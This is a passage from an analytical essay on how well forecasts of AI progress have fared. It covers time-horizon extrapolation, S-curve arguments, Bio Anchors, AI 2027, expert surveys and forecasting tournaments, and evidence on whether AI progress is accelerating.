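Their projections did badly, however. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR estimated time horizons of about 110 to 137 minutes for the leading models of spring and summer 2025, so an inflection point in June 2025 implies a ceiling of around four hours. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as about five hours. According to its update log, METR added that model on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the fit's 15 models did not include it. Opus 4.5's confidence interval was wide enough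 to leave doubt about whether it had passed the ceiling. Its successor, Opus 4.6, removed most of that doubt, because even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

The two-part model has to be judged separately because it did not predict a plateau until the second half of 2026. Starting from GPT-5's horizon and doubling every seven months gives about seven hours in July 2026. Reasoning would then have been near half its own ceiling, so it could have roughly doubled the horizon once more, to perhaps 14 hours. In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's latest update put recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal's figures come second-hand from The Information, and measurements at this length are shaky. But METR would have to be overestimating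 the horizon almost threefold for it to have levelled off at 14 hours.

All of this concerns benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons and slower growth on real work.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. The better one is that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The same problem affects any attempt to use the fit to argue that the ceiling is far away. METR's other reason is that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits as well as an exponential.

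Even a visible bend might not mean that progress had slowed. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, so a model series that improved at a constant rate would move quickly through that range and then seem to slow down.

### Counting systems instead of measuring ability

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, counted the famous AI systems built since 1950 and fitted the running total with a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research. The waves had their midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The sum fitted the totals better than an exponential did (R² = 0.9996 against 0.945). From this they concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024, that the present wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a theoretical breakthrough, and that a technological singularity was unlikely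 in the foreseeable future.

A close fit is expected, because three logistic curves and a starting level give ten adjustable numbers. The midpoint of the third wave is more suspicious, because Jin and colleagues' data ended in 2023 and the fit put the midpoint about a year later, just where Sandberg and colleagues would expect a spurious inflection point. As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers that researchers posted online from 2008 to 2023, and again got a midpoint in late 2024. They take the agreement as confirmation, but it could also come from fitting the same kind of curve to two rising series that stop in the same year.

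The conclusion about the singularity wouldn't follow even if the fit were right. The number of notable systems or papers per year could fall while the systems improved faster than ever, for example if a few companies with huge computers replaced many small research groups.

### Does knowing that a curve must bend help?

The blogger Scott Alexander criticized this whole style of argument in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Alexander accepts that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, but calls the point annoying to raise about AI. Alexander argues that it would be useful only if the bend came before AI reached a worrying level, and that it gives no reason to expect that. Alexander's cautionary examples are the paper by Ge and colleagues, forecasts of solar power, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed steadily falling birth rates leveling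 off.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the bend is to understand what drives the growth. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people are susceptible can forecast an epidemic. In AI, people can estimate how many data centres companies will be able to build, but nobody knows why more computing power keeps producing better models, or whether it will stop. For someone who knows nothing about the mechanism, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has.

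The reasoning is that you are unlikely to have come across a trend right at its end. If every point in its lifetime is equally likely to be the present, the chance that a trend of age a ends within the next x years is

x/(a + x)

When x equals a, the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the current age. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. The median remaining life is then seven years, and the chance that the era ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

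The estimate from Lindy's law depends heavily on when the trend began. If it began in 2010, when the training compute series that O'Neill and colleagues cite starts, the chance that it ends within two years is 11%. Ge and colleagues would say that the relevant trend began with reasoning models in September 2024. On that view, the trend was under two years old when Alexander wrote, and the chance is about 54%. Lindy's law is supposed to be for people who know nothing about the mechanism, but choosing a starting date requires an opinion about it.

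Lindy's law also conflicts with its counterpart for levels. If you know nothing about how high a curve will go, the same reasoning suggests a ceiling of twice the present level, which on a logistic curve puts the inflection point right now. Applied to time, the reasoning suggests seven more years of growth, which would raise the level about 16,000-fold with a six-month doubling time. Sandberg and colleagues explain that the version about levels is worse because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so halfway up is the least likely place to be. They allow that the version about time can help to estimate the inflection point if the starting date is known, though they also cite criticism of it.

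So Alexander's negative point holds up well, and the 22% deserves little weight. Alexander chose the examples because forecasters had called the bend too early, so they show that this happens but not how often. Choosing only cases where forecasters extrapolated too far would make trends look fragile instead.

### One S-curve after another

People who defend extrapolation often accept that every particular technology levels off, but argue that when one source of progress runs out, people find another. Successive S-curves can then add up to a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. When transistors stopped getting faster, chip makers put more of them to work at once. When bigger models became too expensive, developers turned to reasoning models. Because an obstacle is easier to see than a way round it, people who studied the limits of a particular technology have often been right about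 the technology but wrong about the overall trend.

But this argument leaves out timing. The overall curve stays exponential only if each new technology arrives just as the last one fades. Suppose each one multiplies capability by 100 over four years. If they follow each other without a break, capability doubles about every 7 months on average. If each arrives two years after the last has levelled off, the average doubling time is 11 months, and there is no progress during the gaps. Data from the middle of a rise can't show how long the next gap will be, because that depends on a discovery nobody has made yet.

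AI has had gaps before, at least in funding and interest, which collapsed during two "AI winters", usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. It is less clear that capabilities stood still. The best chess programs kept getting stronger through both winters, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Either way, the winters are a poor guide to how long a gap would last today, when far more people are looking for the next idea, with far more funding.

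### Calling the bend in other technologies

Solar power is the standard example of people expecting a bend too soon. Alexander's essay reproduces a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra, which compares the solar power added each year with the projections in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Each edition showed annual additions levelling off at around the latest figure, but each time they kept growing. The agency can reply that these were not forecasts but scenarios that assumed only the policies governments had adopted or announced, though many readers used them as forecasts.

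Oil forecasters made a similar mistake for longer. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, though shale drilling later carried it to new highs. World production kept rising, as did the number of predictions that its peak was imminent. Sandberg and colleagues collected these predictions and found that they had failed fairly consistently, even though the data were plentiful and oil is certainly finite. They found similar failures in forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic. One peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted 14.12 million total infections worldwide, and by September 2021 the true number was at least ten times that.

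Other curves flattened and have stayed flat. The airspeed record climbed for seventy years as jets replaced propellers and then improved. It has not risen since 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane reached about 3,500 km/h. The rocket-powered X-15 had already shown that faster flight was possible, but no government or airline wanted it enough to pay for it. Someone applying Lindy's law to the record in 1976 would have given about a 3% chance that it would stop rising within two years.

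Growth in processor clock speeds, the number of steps a chip carries out per second, slowed even more abruptly. Intel's chips went from about 33 million steps a second in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling roughly every two years. At that rate they would have reached nearly 4,000 billion by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year ran at about 6 billion. Until the early 2000s, engineers could lower a chip's voltage whenever they shrank its transistors, which let them raise its speed without overheating it. Then the transistors became so small that they leaked current, the voltage could not fall much further, and faster chips would have overheated. Intel understood its own chips as well as anyone could, but it had still expected the Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 billion steps a second.

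The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, however, and the chips that train AI models do many calculations at once instead of doing each one faster. Someone who predicted in 2003 that clock speeds would soon level off was right, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that computing power would too.

These cases don't add up to a rule about whether forecasters call the bend too early or too late, because people remember them for their surprising outcomes. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond took a more systematic approach in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They used historical costs for 53 technologies, pretended to stand at many different past dates, extrapolated the trend up to each date and compared the result with what happened next. They treated each technology as having a steady average rate of improvement with random shocks on top. In the simplest version,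 the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

√(τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of years of data behind the estimated trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate along the way. The second comes from getting the rate itself slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead one looks. With five years of data, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. These are errors on a logarithmic scale, so if a one-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.2, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 2.5.

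A forecaster who works this way doesn't have to predict when the curve will bend. The range of outcomes widens with time, both above and below the trend. An ordinary slowdown falls inside that range, but a sudden stop like that of clock speeds may not. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs were clearly falling, so their 53 would not have included any that had stalled early.

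## How good have forecasts of AI progress been?

A forecast of when AI will reach some level depends on the present level, the level that matters and the doubling time. Mistakes in these three numbers affect the forecast by different amounts. Suppose the time horizon is one hour today and we want to know when it will reach one working month, or about 167 hours. The horizon has to double 7.4 times, which takes 52 months if the doubling time is 7 months and 30 months if it is 4.

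If the level that matters is two months instead of one, the horizon needs one more doubling, which adds 7 months or 4, depending on the doubling time. A one-month error in the doubling time moves the date by 7.4 months, because 7.4 doublings remain. Dates are therefore fairly robust to the level but sensitive to the growth rate, and more so the further away the level is.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, ran into this in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon that he thought AI would need before a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coders, from three years of human work to one. From a two-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours is ten doublings, so in a plain extrapolation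 the first change brings the date forward by 15 months. The second change divides the threshold by three but saves only 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. (His model is more complicated than a plain extrapolation, so the parts don't add up exactly.)

All this assumes that the threshold lies somewhere on the curve. In a later update, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and whether any finite horizon would be enough.

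### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 scientists who had published at the leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored their median forecasts in June 2023. The forecasts were too early on six milestones and too late on six. The forecast for the history essay was 2023, which was right. The outcome fell outside the scientists' 90% confidence interval only once, because AI still couldn't beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

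Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 experts, most of them new, and the forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the experts expected, and none came on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% confidence interval. Some had already been met before the survey. For example, a program called Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, but the experts expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the experts had placed four to ten years away.

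Alexander suspects that many people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If a problem seems hard but not hopeless, they say six years, whatever year it is. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. That is about half the shift expected if people had given the same number of years both times. On this view, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because the medium-hard problems happened to be about six years away.

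Researchers' long-range forecasts have depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016, their median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. For when machines could do the same in every occupation, which Grace regarded as nearly the same question, it was 2138. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median for tasks was now 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey, but the median for occupations was still as late as 2116. Nobody can check these dates yet, but the 69-year gap between the two wordings suggests that most respondents had no settled view.

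The largest error was in mathematics. The 2016 panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected it in 2037. AI reached that level in 2026. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal before 2027. After AI systems proved dozens of specialised theorems, Cotra decided that this forecast had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). By early March, Cotra's January forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year looked too low.

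### Crowds and tournaments

Metaculus is a forecasting website that gives more weight to users who have been right before. One of its most popular questions is when a single AI system will be able to pass a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and hold up in a long conversation with judges. According to Alexander, the crowd's forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and dropped sharply again around April 2022. Many users attributed that drop to Google's PaLM, a larger model of a familiar kind, which showed that adding computing power still worked. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed the forecast.

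If the 2023 answer was right, the answer three years earlier was off by 25 years. Forecasts of a distant threshold can easily swing this much, even though such swings look foolish. If 30 doublings remain, changing the estimated doubling time by six months moves the date by 15 years.

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked sooner. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. A Google model reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, close to the score forecast for June 2025.

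Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best scores, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU (a collection of multiple-choice exams), were both near the middle of his predicted ranges. Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's median for MMLU was again far too low, at 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that just combining two published methods should give about 74%. Steinhardt made his forecasts by listing the improvements that researchers could make and estimating how much each would add. He forgot that larger models also train on more data, and two forecasts are a small sample, but the method at least makes a forecaster consider what people already know how to do.

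The largest formal test was a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record on questions of all kinds. AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%.

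Unlikely things do happen, and these four results are not independent. Faster progress in language models was behind all of them, so someone who misjudged that one trend would get all four wrong. But the participants expected far more progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture than there was, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasts from both groups were no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suit such a rule.

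By 2025 forecasters had adjusted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best results would be at the end of that year. The table shows their median answers next to the Hypermind forecasts from 2021.

| Benchmark | Forecast for | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
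| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to mislead) | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
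| OSWorld (simple computer use) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

Measured in odds rather than percentage points, the MATH result was seven times the forecast. The largest error of 2025, on Cybench, was less than threefold, and the SWE-bench forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7.

That may not mean people had learned. The 421 respondents were mostly readers of an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than Hypermind's professionals. Within the survey, however, people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected them later.

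### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Cotra's report, usually called *Bio Anchors*, tried to replace intuition with a calculation. It first estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do everything as well as people. These estimates are based on biology, with one using the computing power of a human brain and another using all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. The report then estimates how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the computation available for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The median date for such an AI was 2052.

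In 2026, Alexander revisited Cotra's calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of its assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, but she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she had projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

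According to Alexander, computation had to grow by about twelve factors of ten, which takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's model combined many estimates of the required growth, so a single division can't reproduce its forecast.) A tenfold error in the computation needed would have moved the date by only one or two years. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

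It is too early to call the method sound, as Alexander does when he concludes that one bad number spoiled it. The date of 2030 agrees with what many people in the field now believe, but nobody has built the AI in question, so there is no outcome to compare it with. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the computation needed was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Under exponential growth, an error in the computation needed usually moves the date only a little, but here the uncertainty was enormous. The evolution estimate, 10^45 operations, was 22 factors of ten above GPT-3. At the measured growth rate, reaching it would take 21 years instead of 12.

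Cotra's inaccurate estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered this rate to allow for the difficulty of more general tasks, and wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones. Using the study's figure unadjusted would have raised her forecast for the growth of effective compute only to about 4.7-fold a year.

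A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued instead that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion beforehand. On this view, if Cotra had chosen a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 change of her median to 2040 followed the direction of general opinion, and that she attributed it largely to thinking and talking rather than to events. Alexander replied that only one suitable study had existed, so Cotra had little room to choose a different figure. Neither explanation is easy to test, but the first is enough to account for most of the error.

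The report also treated the growth rates as fixed numbers. Within two years, Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research pointed out that this made the report overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate. The growth rate affects the date more than anything else in the calculation, so leaving out its uncertainty was a bigger mistake than leaving out the uncertainty in any other input.

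### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. The title misled many readers, because 2027 was only the authors' most likely single year. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. When the authors later lengthened their estimates, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects this mistake and lists the authors' earlier dates.

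| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

By April 2026, both medians had since moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's has stayed within a range of about four years since late 2022, and his earlier changes were much larger. Lifland's moved nearly three decades earlier between 2021 and 2025, which shows that even people who study the question full time can later change their views a great deal.

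*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace described in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a step the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. The project had expected the best SWE-bench score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The project had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now estimates the lead at two months at most.

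Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of this increase may come from the scoring, because the authors had dropped some predictions, including the 2025 benchmark predictions. They also used three measures to predict when AI will take over programming: time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. The authors also concede that they may unconsciously have picked numbers that confirmed their existing views.

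### Forecasts from inside the laboratories

In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser simply extended the trends on METR's time horizon and on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work products from 44 occupations. He predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026.

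On METR's measure, the first prediction came true early. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, probably passed eight hours, and later models went well past a day. The second came true on GDPval within three months, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had equalled or beaten professionals in 71% of comparisons. But when Hong tested models on Epoch AI's office work in November 2026, none met the standard for employees. Extending the trend lines was an excellent way to forecast test results, but it was less certain to show how well models would do an employer's work.

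Dario Amodei's best-known forecast is harder to score. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That autumn he said the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but it wasn't true of software in general. In the spring, the heads of Google and Microsoft had put the share at their own companies at around 30%, and most companies were behind them. Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant, so his supporters and critics could both claim to be right.

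The same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to work unsupervised for days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt restated this as a testable prediction and gave it about a 6% chance. He credited the company with making a prediction but regretted that it hadn't named intermediate steps that outsiders could check. As of early December 2026, the deadline is still a few months away.

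### Forecasts that came too early

Most of the forecasts so far underestimated progress, but AI also has a long history of forecasts that overestimated it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan. But by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, and American hospitals were struggling to hire enough. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to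 patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so even a correct forecast about reading images would not have been enough to predict demand for radiologists.

Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in every car. Waymo had been carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020, but its whole fleet in late 2025 was about 2,500 cars.

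Self-driving cars had to be far more reliable than a good demonstration suggested, because a car that handles 99% of journeys still needs a driver. They seem to be an exception to the rule that errors about the level of capability cause little delay, but the length of the delay depends on the rate of improvement. A tenfold error adds 20 months if reliability doubles every six months, and ten years if it doubles only every three years.

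### Slow on benchmarks, fast on the economy?

Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If he is right, benchmark forecasts should mostly have underestimated progress, or at best matched it, and forecasts of economic effects should mostly have placed them too early.

The first part fits the years up to 2023 well. Every group that Steinhardt or the Forecasting Research Institute scored underestimated progress on at least some of the important benchmarks, and the 2022 expert panel underestimated it on nearly all of them. The exception, recognising deliberately altered images, tested robustness rather than ability. The evidence for 2025 is mixed. Of the five benchmark forecasts in Epoch AI's survey, two were about right, two were too low and one was too high. *AI 2027*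 also predicted faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred.

The second part holds for some economic effects and fails for others. Forecasts that AI would replace a whole occupation, such as radiologists or drivers, have been too early. The AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at AI companies. Epoch AI's forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Yet the same forecasters, who were more enthusiastic than almost anyone, underestimated the combined revenue of three leading AI companies by half.

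Much of this is because AI can bring in revenue without replacing workers. A company can spend heavily on AI coding tools and keep all its programmers. It can replace them only when AI handles the last and hardest parts of the job, and even then it needs time to reorganise. So the record supports the narrower conclusion that people have expected AI to take over whole jobs sooner than it has, but have underestimated its sales and, at least until about 2023, its test scores.

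### Which forecasts get scored

Famous AI forecasts are a biased sample, as are famous cases from other technologies. People remember Hinton's forecast because it was wrong and the superforecasters' 2.3% because it was so low, but they rarely quote forecasters who correctly predicted an ordinary year.

Complete records are better evidence because they include failures that people might otherwise forget. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded every prediction it made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 of the 69 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. But its authors still choose what to predict, and the 48% hit rate doesn't show how likely the predictions were to come true. That rate would be excellent if each prediction had a one-in-five chance, but poor if each was nearly certain.

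Tournaments fix their questions in advance and collect probabilities, which solves much of this, but their results are still biased towards short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute could score only 38 of its 172 questions three years later. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 111 questions from 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The questions that stay open longest include the ones people care about most, such as when AI will match humans at everything.

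Forecasters also tend to be asked about benchmarks that AI companies compete on and then work to improve their scores on. Fast progress on MATH or SWE-bench may therefore overstate how fast AI was improving at things nobody was measuring.

Vague forecasts cannot be scored. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight major predictions from a widely read 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It counts three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, so after two years only one had a final verdict. *AI 2027* gave dates and percentages, and the team behind it later published its own grades for the forecast. It still got worse press for being somewhat slow than many vaguer predictions got for having almost no content.

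Even a good record on short-term forecasts may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risks of this century. On a question due in 2030, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists.

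## Is AI progress itself speeding up?

The arrival date of a distant milestone depends more on the doubling time than on any other number, and estimates of the doubling time have been falling. METR put it at about seven months in March 2025, about four in January 2026 and about 3.6 in November. A real rise in the growth rate would bring every later milestone closer. But steady growth can also seem to speed up when it reaches levels that people care about, and an estimate can fall because it uses a different test or period.

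### METR's doubling time

The seven-month figure is an average over six years. Kwa and colleagues noticed that the time horizon seemed to grow faster from 2024 on, but had only six models to go by. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the trend for three periods, as measured before and after METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models.

| Period | Doubling time, 170 old tasks | Doubling time, 228 new tasks |
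|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, as it would if the growth rate were rising. But the two columns cover mostly the same AI models, and the new tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. So part of the fall from seven months to four came from a later starting date, and part from different tasks.

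Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones for the November update. The resulting doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between January's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. This suggests that the faster growth continued through 2026, but not that it sped up further.

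Errors in the human timings probably don't explain the change. When ErnestScribbler counted people's failed attempts as well as their successes, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%, but the doubling time barely changed.

The scale could explain some of the apparent speed-up, because of the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in early 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in February 2025, so the leading models crossed this stretch during the years when growth seemed to pick up. However, growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. Opus 4.5's confidence interval gives a range of 2.5 to 6 months for that doubling time.

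### The Epoch Capabilities Index

On Epoch AI's index, steady progress adds the same number of points each year, so a speed-up would appear as more points per year. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so this rate implies a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent measures would be, because Epoch AI derived the five-point rule by comparing its index with METR's horizons.

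Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them, apparently starting with the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up. A new training method might also raise the growth rate only once, in which case later milestones would arrive sooner but growth would not keep accelerating.

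The November 2026 scores were above the trend. Epoch AI's newsletter put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain should take about four months, but this one took about two. However, records always come in jumps, and two models released within days of each other can't establish a new slope. Differences of a few points also mean little, since Lee's breakdown had GPT-6 Astra at 166 rather than 169.

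*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection. Telling whether capability is accelerating requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of heating, and AI has no such scale. This is a good reason to distrust claims about capability in general. It weakens the claim that the time horizon is doubling faster less, and that claim is enough for someone who only wants to know when the horizon will reach a week or a month.

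### What METR found at Anthropic

Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so the public record lags behind. METR got a closer look at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company during this period, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the analysis but did not pay it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

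METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, if the time horizon had been doubling every four months, it would now be doubling about every two.

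The figure depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

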